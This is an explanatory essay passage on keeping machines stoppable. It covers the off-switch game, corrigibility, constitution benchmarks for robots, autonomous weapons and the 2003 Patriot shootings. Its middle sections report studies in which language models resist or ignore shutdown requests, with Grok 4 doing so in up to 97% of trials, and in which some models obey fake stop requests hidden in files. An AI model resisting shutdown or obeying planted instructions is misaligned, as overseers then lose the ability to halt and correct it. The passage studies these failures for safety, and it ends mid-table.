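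*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats this as a general problem, because nobody can write a score that rewards the right behaviour in every situation. It compares such a score to an employment contract, which cannot cover every event either. An employee may also have interests that differ from the company's, but a robot starts with none of its own, so any conflict comes from what people left out of its instructions.

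In the best-known extreme case, made famous by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine ordered to make as many paper clips as possible takes over the world's resources to do it. The order sets no limit on how many paper clips to make. A hospital that asks a machine for as many deliveries as possible makes the same mistake.

### Asimov's Three Laws as a design

Designers can add rules that limit how a machine pursues its goal. Isaac Asimov proposed the most famous set in his 1942 story "Runaround":

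1. A robot must not injure people, or let them come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey people's orders, unless the First Law forbids it.
3. It must protect itself, unless that conflicts with the first two laws.

Asimov's laws of robotics fail even in his own fiction. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) recounts his story of a robot called Speedy, which is sent to fetch fuel that people on Mercury need. The fuel lies somewhere dangerous to the robot. Speedy has to obey the order, but the Third Law also requires it to protect itself, so it runs in circles until a man puts himself in danger and the First Law, which requires it to protect humans, overrides both.

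The First Law has its own problems. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that a robot following it strictly might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, because surgery involves cutting the patient. The law's ban on allowing harm through inaction is also far too broad for a hospital, where somebody is always at risk. A robot that took it literally would never be free to do routine jobs such as delivering linen.

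The ranking of the laws also makes the robot hard to switch off. An order to stop falls under the Second Law, and the First Law outranks it. If a robot is carrying urgent drugs and its software predicts that a patient will suffer without them, the laws require it to keep going, even if someone is trying to stop it because the prediction is wrong.

For decades, a more basic objection was that the laws were written in English, which made them hard to program into a machine. When asked about them in 2009, one roboticist replied, "how the heck do you program that?" Foundation models have removed this difficulty, because a developer can now put written rules directly into a model's instructions.

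### Written constitutions for robots

Sermanet and colleagues call such a set of rules a constitution, and they generated many of them automatically. In one method, an AI model adds a hazard, such as a chainsaw or a small child, to a photograph of an ordinary room and writes a rule that would prevent an accident. In another step, called auto-amending, a model invents a situation in which a rule gives a bad result and then revises the rule. For the First Law, this produced a version that requires the robot to minimise harm, which would permit the surgery.

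To compare constitutions, the team built the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. The questions come from edited photographs, injury records from American hospitals, and moral dilemmas, including the paper-clip case. The score is the percentage of answers that match human judgement, and guessing scores about 50%.

The team tested 339 constitutions on the model Gemini 1.5 Pro, running each test first normally and then with an added instruction to treat good as bad while still obeying the constitution. The second run imitates a model that an attacker has corrupted. The table gives some of the results.

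| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Corrupted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| The Three Laws after ten amendments | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 rules based on science fiction, with two amendments | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules based on images, with ten amendments | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

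The paper's headline result of 84.3% is an average across the normal and corrupted versions of the model. In the normal version, the winning constitution scored only about four points more than no constitution, and even that comparison is uneven because a model without a constitution is asked a vaguer question about whether the instruction is desirable. Constitutions helped much more when the model was corrupted. A broad rule such as "minimise harm" leaves much more to the model's own idea of good and bad than a specific rule such as "stay inside the fence", which may be why amending Asimov's laws lowered their score.

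Longer constitutions are not always better. A constitution with six rules scored highest on the injury questions, at 94.7%. The longest one in the table is about as long as a short novel, so few people would check it and a robot would take longer to process it.

Models also have to interpret their constitutions. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because its rules protected fragile objects. The benchmark measures judgements about instructions and does not show how a robot would behave. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also old now, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

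The team proposes running the constitution on a separate, protected "safety brain" that would check the main model's commands, but has not built one. It did test the idea on seven dangerous driving commands that attackers had obtained from a model. Several constitutions caught all seven. A model with no constitution also caught all seven after the team told it to reason step by step and reminded it that the situation was real.

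### Why a goal can lead to resistance

A developer could write "accept being switched off" into a machine's constitution, but the rule may conflict with the machine's goal. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the difficulty with this, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates with a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. A machine may have a reason to resist being switched off because it can't achieve its goal afterwards.

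Suppose a robot has 30 deliveries left today and its software estimates a 10% chance that the control room will halt it before it makes any of them, so its expected total is 27. If it gave up one delivery to block the halt command, it would complete 29. Software that plans only to maximise deliveries would therefore block the command, even though nobody programmed it to survive and it doesn't fear being off. The same reasoning applies to almost any other task, so researchers call staying switched on an "instrumentally convergent" goal, meaning one that helps a machine achieve many different final goals.

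The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this reasoning proves less than people often claim. A machine may have several goals, perhaps including respecting people's wishes, so staying on could help with deliveries and still be the worse choice overall. Anyone who expects machines to resist shutdown even when they are about to cause a catastrophe must also explain why the machines' other goals would not outweigh the task.

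Thorstad makes a similar objection to a mathematical argument by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They assume that a trained machine is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. Many such goals favour staying on in a new situation, so the machine seems likely to resist being switched off. Thorstad replies that machines generalise from experience, and that one trained not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

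Thorstad's objections show that a machine won't inevitably resist being switched off. But they don't apply to a robot whose only goal is to make as many deliveries as possible, because it has no other goal that could outweigh that one. A foundation model picks up many tendencies in training, and only tests can show which one prevails when they conflict.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human. It can act without consulting the human, propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same situation as a game in which nature first sets U, which the human can see but the robot can't.

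The robot's goal is to get the best result for the human, and it has to estimate what that is. Suppose a hospital robot could clear a bedside tray. This is worth +10 with probability 0.95, but −20 with probability 0.05, because an oxygen tube may be lying across the tray. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5

If it waits for a nurse who always decides correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one:

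0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5

Waiting is worth 1 point more, which is exactly the expected harm she prevents. With a perfect human, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

The first term is the expected benefit of good actions, here 9.5, and the second is the expected harm of bad ones, here 1. Neither can be negative, so waiting for a perfect human never makes the result worse. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better.

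Now suppose the nurse makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.95 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.05 × (−20) × e = 9.5 − 10.5e

This is more than 8.5 only if e is below 1 / 10.5, or about 9.5%. If the nurse is wrong more often than that, a robot whose goal is the best outcome for her patients does better by ignoring her.

The limit depends heavily on how confident the robot is. In the table, the values stay at +10 and −20 and only the probability of harm changes.

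| Estimated chance of harm | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Waiting is better if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A robot that is certain an action is good has no reason to accept any risk of human error. This is dangerous if the certainty is misplaced. Suppose the real chance of harm is 5%, but the robot estimates 0.1%, and the nurse errs 1% of the time. The robot calculates that it should bypass her and gets an average of 8.5 per action, compared with about 9.4 if it had waited.

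Most of the loss from an unreliable nurse comes from the good actions she blocks, which make up 9.5 of the 10.5 in the formula. A nurse who approves everything because she is tired blocks no good actions, but she also prevents no harm, so waiting for her is worth 8.5, the same as acting at once. The robot then has no reason to wait for her approval.

Sometimes a machine should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the child should not be given an off switch. But a robot using the same calculation that leads the car to ignore a toddler would also ignore a competent nurse if its software underestimated her.

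Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less certain of what people want. But the paper finds that a robot less certain than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

The game also assumes that the hardest part of the problem is solved, because its robot already has the goal of doing whatever is best for the human. The robot in the earlier example has only the goal of making deliveries, so it would learn nothing relevant from a nurse's objection. The game's robot also has no source of information other than the human's decision. According to the paper, a robot with other sources might do better by disabling the switch, learning more, and then deciding for itself.

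### Learning from interruptions

A robot that learns while it works could learn to avoid being stopped. Suppose porters often halt robots in one corridor because children play there. Trips through that corridor would then produce fewer deliveries, and the software may start to avoid the corridor or the porters.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, models a stop as an interruption that forces the machine to change its behaviour, according to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. If the frequency of interruptions stays within certain limits, "off-policy" learning methods still find the best behaviour for the given score, as if nobody had interfered.

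An off-policy method can learn about one way of behaving while the machine behaves in another. Q-learning, a standard example, updates its estimate of an action's value towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, γ is a discount on later rewards, and the last term is the estimated value of the best action in the next situation. The formula uses that value even if a porter forces the robot to do something else, so the forced stop does not lower the estimate for entering the corridor.

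The guarantee covers what the machine learns from stops that work, but it does not ensure that a machine able to plan around a stop will not interfere with the button. "Best behaviour" in the guarantee also means best for the given score, so if the score ignores sleeping patients, the robot will still learn to drive through their ward.

### The unsolved part of corrigibility

Nate Soares and colleagues wanted more than a machine that tolerates a stop. In 2015 they described a corrigible machine, one that accepts correction, retraining and shutdown by the people responsible for it. As Thorstad summarises their conditions, such a machine:

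- tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to change it or switch it off;
- does not manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a stop button, if they break;
- preserves their ability to correct it as it develops.

Soares and colleagues tried to adjust a machine's goal so that it would allow a shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result of that work was a machine that is indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. An indifferent hospital robot gains nothing by blocking a stop command, but it also gains nothing by reporting a broken stop button or making sure the button still works after a software update. Indifference alone therefore does not satisfy the last two conditions.

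The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proved that, under six assumptions about how a machine ranks outcomes, a machine that is not indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed will try to influence whether it is. It will try to prevent the pressing if it expects to do better with the button unpressed, and will try to get somebody to press the button if it expects to do better that way. One assumption is that the machine cares only about what happens after the button is pressed or left unpressed, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

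Thorstad objects that a request to stop changes the situation. His dog prefers to eat disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when told to. A machine can likewise prefer to continue when nobody objects and to stop when somebody does, partly because the request is evidence that continuing would be harmful. The off-switch game uses the same reasoning, which works only for a machine that already gives weight to what people want.

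One proposed solution is to train machines to have no preference about how long they run. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent this way to collect coins in small simulated worlds. For any given running time, the agent collected nearly as many coins as possible, but it chose between shorter and longer running times almost at random.

Thorstad points out that an agent that is neutral about how long it runs can get less done. Suppose a hospital robot can make 10 deliveries before its battery runs out, or plug itself in and make 40. A neutral robot would choose each option half the time and average 25 deliveries. The hospital could make up the loss by having porters plug the robots in, but it would need a similar arrangement for every other useful way of keeping a robot running.

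### A robot dog and thirteen language models

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a physical test of shutdown resistance. Palisade gave a large language model control of a four-legged robot and told the model to patrol a room. The model received images from the robot's camera and issued movement commands. Pressing a red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at its next action.

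When the model saw a person press the button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten trials, the true rate for the physical robot could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown made resistance less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

The robot experiment followed a much larger one that used only software. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Each model had to solve a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, it received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The team counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and carried on.

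When given no instruction about shutdown, 8 of the 13 models resisted it at least once in 1,000 trials, according to ScienceAlert. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 never resisted unless the team told them to. When the user's message included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5. Grok 4's rate changed much less.

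| Instruction to Grok 4 | Trials with resistance |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| Allow the shutdown | 72% |
| Allow it even if the task is unfinished | 67% |
| Allowing it takes priority over every other instruction | 2% |
| Allow the shutdown, placed in the system prompt | 97% |

Most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions and should carry more authority. This result matters more for design than Grok 4's very high rates of resistance, because a robot maker would naturally put a safety rule in the system prompt.

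### Whether ambiguous instructions explain it

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed that the models resisted shutdown because they had conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, with no clear priority between them. This is a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. When the researchers stated clearly that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, resistance fell to zero in all three models they tested, and it stayed there even when they told the models that a newer model would replace them. The models also complied when ordered to shut down after finishing the task.

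A small replication has since reproduced part of this result. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, OpenAI's o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's original instructions, compared with the 23% Palisade had found for the same model. With wording based on DeepMind's, it resisted in none of 100 runs, which suggests a true rate below about 3%.

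The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Palisade also attributes the behaviour to a drive to complete the task. The DeepMind experiments are good evidence against a strong drive to survive. They are weaker evidence that the problem is harmless, because a robot that blocks a stop command to finish its round is as hard to stop as one that blocks it to survive.

If ambiguous instructions cause the resistance, clearer ones should help, and in these tests they helped a great deal. But the hospital would have to find wording that works for its own model on every task, and recheck it after each update. Even with Palisade's strongest wording, Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time. If each of 200 robots had a 2% chance of resisting, about four would keep going after a command to stop the fleet.

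Thorstad adds that nothing harmful was at stake in the maths test, and that most of the resistance to explicit instructions came from one of the 13 models. Both points limit what the experiment can show about catastrophes. But a hospital also needs its robots to stop for ordinary reasons, such as a wet floor, and a single unreliable model can cause trouble in a hospital that uses it.

### Knowing who gave the order

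*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models by inserting a request to stop into recordings of software agents at work and observing how each model responded. The 63,000 tests used two sets of programming tasks and a set of real conversations with developers. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from an authorised operator.

With this check available, models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks. The team also ran a smaller test without signatures, and another with fake stop requests hidden in files the agents had to read. The table shows the results for one set of programming tasks.

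| Model | Ignored a real request, with signature check | Ignored a real request, without it | Obeyed a fake request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

If stop requests aren't signed, an outsider can easily stop a model that obeys any text telling it to stop, while a more suspicious model may ignore its own operator. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the first problem and Qwen had the second. A robot that reads labels and screens through its camera could encounter a fake request on a note taped to a wall.

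Signatures reduced the conflict but did not end it. In the developer conversations, 61% of failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. One request was to stop because the model had used 95% of its computing budget, and Kimi replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

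Biyani and colleagues tested whether models comply with a request, and gave them no chance to interfere with the shutdown itself. Their figures therefore can't be compared with Schlatter and colleagues' results, and Grok 4.6's low rate does not prove that xAI has fixed the problem seen in Grok 4. The tests involved no robots. Outside judges could usually recognise the programming tests as evaluations, so the models may have recognised them too and behaved better than they would in real use.

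When people send a model a written request to shut down, the model still decides whether to comply. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that even a firmly worded instruction is one more consideration in that decision. The model's output has no effect until another program carries it out, so people's ability to halt the system also depends on what that program is allowed to do and who sets its permissions.

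The hospital's pause command should therefore go straight to a controller that the model cannot alter, rather than to the model as a message alongside the nurses' requests.

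## Human control of armed machines

Armed machines have the same control loops and autonomy levels as other machines, but their designers intend them to do harm, and an enemy deliberately tries to disrupt those loops. A hospital robot that loses contact with its control room can stop and wait for a porter, but an attack drone that stops when its radio link fails is useless to the army that launched it. The enemy therefore has a strong reason to jam the link.

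### Why armies want weapons that act alone

Attacks can arrive faster than people can deal with them. A missile flying at 700 metres per second covers 42 kilometres in a minute, so a crew that detects it at that distance has a minute to identify it, decide whether to fire, and fire. If ten missiles arrive together and each takes 15 seconds to check, the crew can check only four in that minute.

When the US military revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026, it added a chapter warning that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine is not public, but Bloomberg journalists reviewed it, and NDTV carried their report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

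Jamming is another reason to make weapons autonomous. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes operating without reliable communications as the expected benefit of autonomous weapons. A drone that loses its link can fly home, land, circle or carry on with the attack. If it does anything except carry on, a jammer is enough to defeat it. A drone that carries on has to choose its own target only if nobody marked one before the link failed. If a pilot had already marked a tank, the software only has to keep following that tank.

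Autonomy also lets one person direct more drones. Suppose a flight lasts 20 minutes. A pilot who steers for the whole flight can fly one drone. If software does the flying and a person spends one minute checking the target, the fan-out formula gives (1 + 19) / 1 = 20 drones. But if all 20 reach their targets in the same minute to overwhelm the defences, the operator has three seconds for each and can check very little.

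Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. That figure includes drones that people steer, but it explains why armies want more drones. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It is still a plan, with a target date of October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

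### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet over Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar tracks. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

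The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. The object was actually the Tornado, which had just begun descending towards its base. The software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which prompts an aircraft to identify itself automatically. The Tornado's descent fitted the profile, and it did not reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

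The crew were in the loop, because they launched the missile themselves and could have held their fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. They also lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board listed "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, referring to the crew's lack of full links to headquarters rather than to a machine acting alone.

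Two kinds of IFF could have prevented the mistake. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for it. Loading them might have saved the Tornado, though a power failure could have disabled both kinds.

The board also thought the software's criteria for a hostile missile were far too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. Suppose 10,000 friendly flights pass a battery, one in 200 has an undetected IFF fault, and one in ten of those matches the criteria. The software then raises five false alarms. If the enemy fires one real missile in the same period, five of the six alarms are false, and a crew that trusts every alarm will fire at five friendly aircraft.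 If the criteria matched only one in 100 of the faulty aircraft, the software would raise one false alarm in 20,000 flights. Tighter criteria are, however, more likely to miss an unfamiliar missile.

The American investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures and rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft.

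Patriots made the same kind of mistake again within weeks. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that a Patriot system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as an enemy missile and shot it down, killing Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, an American jet fired on a Patriot's radar.

After the Tornado inquiry, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The board asked for closer coordination between airspace planners and the people running operations. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said these changes were under way. The US Army was responsible for any changes to the Patriot's criteria and its crews' training, and the board asked British liaison officers to follow up on its actions.

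### Meaningful human control

Many people who want limits on autonomous weapons ask for "meaningful human control". The Patriot crew had the power to refuse, but that was evidently not enough to give them this kind of control. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions that would be enough for meaningful human control.

The weapon must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If an officer would spare a building on learning it was a school, the weapon must behave differently when the building is a school. Its actions must also trace back to at least one designer or operator who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. These conditions apply to the whole system, including the crew, their training and their orders,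 and do not require anyone to approve each shot.

The Patriot battery failed to respond to the relevant reasons, which were its commanders' aims of destroying hostile missiles and protecting their own aircraft. The software reacted to a descending path and a missing signal, and the crew had no other information that might have corrected it. It is less clear whether the shooting traces back to a suitable person. The crew chose to fire without understanding how easily the software could mistake an aircraft for a missile. The people who wrote the software's criteria presumably understood them better, but they did not decide where the battery would stand or which aircraft would fly past. Several people each understood part of the system, but the condition requires one person who understood enough of it.

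Suppose a drone loses its link over a town and its software picks out a vehicle to attack. If the software recognises only the outline of a military truck, it will attack a truck full of prisoners as readily as one full of shells, so it does not respond to the reasons that would guide any lawful commander. The drone's operator can answer for the attack only if they knew that the drone would select a target without them after losing contact, and roughly what it might select.

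The same drone might meet both conditions at sea. An officer who has studied its test results could set it to attack one class of warship and ditch itself after an hour, then send it into an area with no civilian shipping. No human would be in the loop, but the officer would have more control over the outcome than the Patriot crew had.

This result is useful because it directs attention to information, training and the choice of place as well as to the launch button. But the philosophers' conditions do not specify how much understanding is enough, so a government could claim to meet them by naming a responsible officer who has attended a briefing.

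### Evidence from the battlefield

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), operators directed the drone towards the station and its software then chose what to hit, probably some propane tanks. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage identified an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer, and software that appeared to select targets by sight.

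The computer shows that the drone could have run such software, but it does not prove that the software made the final choice on that flight. Some of the evidence also comes from officers of a country at war with Russia. And people still chose the petrol station. If they meant to hit it, the drone carried out their intentions accurately, and they are responsible for the wrong. "Relevant reasons" must therefore include the legal and moral reasons for sparing civilians as well as the operator's purpose.

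Cases like this don't show how common autonomous attacks are. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that militaries are adding more autonomous functions, but that public information often does not show what part people played in a particular attack. The same drone may be able to follow a target that a pilot has marked or find one by itself, and a software setting may determine which it does. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service judged that autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread development, and noted that senior American officials had not confirmed whether the United States had any.

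### What American policy requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person in the loop.

Suppose a commander orders drones to destroy any armoured vehicle inside a five-kilometre square between two and three in the morning. The directive may allow this even if nobody sees the vehicles before the drones strike, because she has used her judgment about how, when, where and why to attack. A rule requiring a person in the loop, by contrast, would oblige somebody to approve each target. American officials explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that its meaning can vary between weapons,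 settings and even functions of one weapon.

The directive does impose other duties, according to the Congressional Research Service. Operators need training in the limits of a weapon's autonomy and a display they can readily understand. The training in particular would have helped the Patriot crew. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request further instructions. A drone that has lost its link cannot request them, so it would have to break off. If machine learning changes the weapon's software, the military must test the weapon again.

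Senior officials must approve the weapons that the directive covers before formal development and again before the military fields them. These officials judge whether human involvement is appropriate, but they work for the department that wants the weapons. The deputy secretary of defence can waive their review in cases of "urgent military need". The outside check is a recent law that requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

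US allies use similarly flexible wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American phrase with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed by the end of September, apparently without a new version being published. The memorandum calls for AI that is "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct it. It also orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This involves the same trade-off as the hospital's permission timers, because a rule that prevents a supplier from switching off a weapon during a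 battle also prevents it from stopping a faulty one on its own authority.

The revised targeting doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. It warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The current practice the official described is stricter than the directive requires, so the Pentagon could change it without violating the directive.

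### Whether machines should decide to use force

The best argument for autonomous weapons is that they might kill fewer people by mistake. A soldier who thinks an approaching car holds a bomb may shoot because he could die if he waits. A machine isn't alive, so its designers can make it hold fire until the threat is confirmed. The US government argued in 2018 that automatic identification and tracking can let weapons hit military targets more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

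The Patriot shooting fits part of this argument. The crew fired to save themselves, and an unmanned battery could have waited, at the risk of losing a radar. But the crew believed they were in danger because the software had identified the Tornado as a threat, and a battery that fired automatically on the same criteria would have shot it down too. Waiting helps only if the machine is collecting information that could change whether it fires, such as the aircraft's later flight path.

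The American argument is also much stronger for some tasks than for others. International law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions, and avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Software may become better than a tired gunner at recognising a tank. But deciding whether the tank is worth destroying when a family is sheltering beside it requires a judgement about its military value at that moment, which a camera cannot provide. A News reports that the UN human rights office doubts that machines can make such assessments.

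Another objection is that machines could escalate a fight before anyone understands it, much as the two booksellers' programs drove up each other's prices. Suppose two countries' border drones return fire within two seconds. One drone mistakes a flare for a shot and fires, and a minute later the two sides have exchanged 30 shots. An officer who needs a minute to find out what is happening would be too late to prevent this, whereas a person involved from the start might have recognized the flare. Designers can limit the escalation, for example by requiring each drone to ask permission after one shot, but a commander who expects the enemy to have no such limit will be tempted to remove it.

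Responsibility is harder to settle, because someone who launches an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The American memorandum keeps commanders responsible, which gives a court a starting point. But a court may be reluctant to punish a commander for an attack that she neither ordered nor could have foreseen, and the programmer may not even have known of the place where it happened. Armies have the same difficulty with complex weapons that people fire, as the Tornado inquiry's long list of contributory factors shows, but autonomy makes it worse because no person chooses the specific target.

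### The United Nations talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but did not decide whether the rules would be binding. The convention's review conference then met in Geneva from 16 November until after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

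Experts will spend two years developing an "instrument" on autonomous weapons and will recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN conference did not give them a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

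About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* lists Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the sponsors of a proposal to start formal negotiations. Ukraine, which depends heavily on drones, was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Diplomats said that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had caused some formal sessions to be cancelled (InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026)).

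In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. That is a weaker demand than calling for a binding treaty, which may explain why so many more states backed it.

Some supporters of a treaty want to ban only some autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit those whose effects nobody can predict and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots has a similar position. Both would probably allow a ship to shoot down incoming missiles automatically, within limits. Humanitarian law already applies to every weapon, as opponents of a treaty can point out, but it does not specify how much a person must know before launching one that picks its own targets.

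The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a treaty in 2028 as well. Some observers and former military officers think states should be ready to negotiate outside the convention. That would be quicker, but the countries that make the weapons could stay out, as the United States and Russia did from the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Any treaty would also be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles in a warehouse, but they would have to examine a drone's software to learn whether the drone chooses its own targets, and its owner could change the software after they left.

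## From single failures to lasting loss of control

When a single machine goes wrong, people normally recover within minutes or hours. A failure becomes a loss of control only if it spreads to many machines and then lasts, because people can neither correct the machines nor manage without them. Software changes can reach many machines quickly, since an owner who can rewrite one drone's software after the inspectors leave can usually do the same to every copy of the drone that night.

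The table lists five ways this could happen. In the last row, a "misaligned" AI system is one whose goals conflict with those of the people responsible for it.

| Route | Premise most in doubt | Design choice that widens it | Design choice that narrows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fault or hostile command reaches a whole fleet | People cannot fix or replace the machines before the harm becomes permanent | One channel that updates and commands every machine at once | Updates in stages, and stops that work locally |
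| People rebuild skills and workplaces around machines | People could not relearn the work in time | Buildings and tools that only machines can use | Trained stand-ins, and equipment that people can also use |
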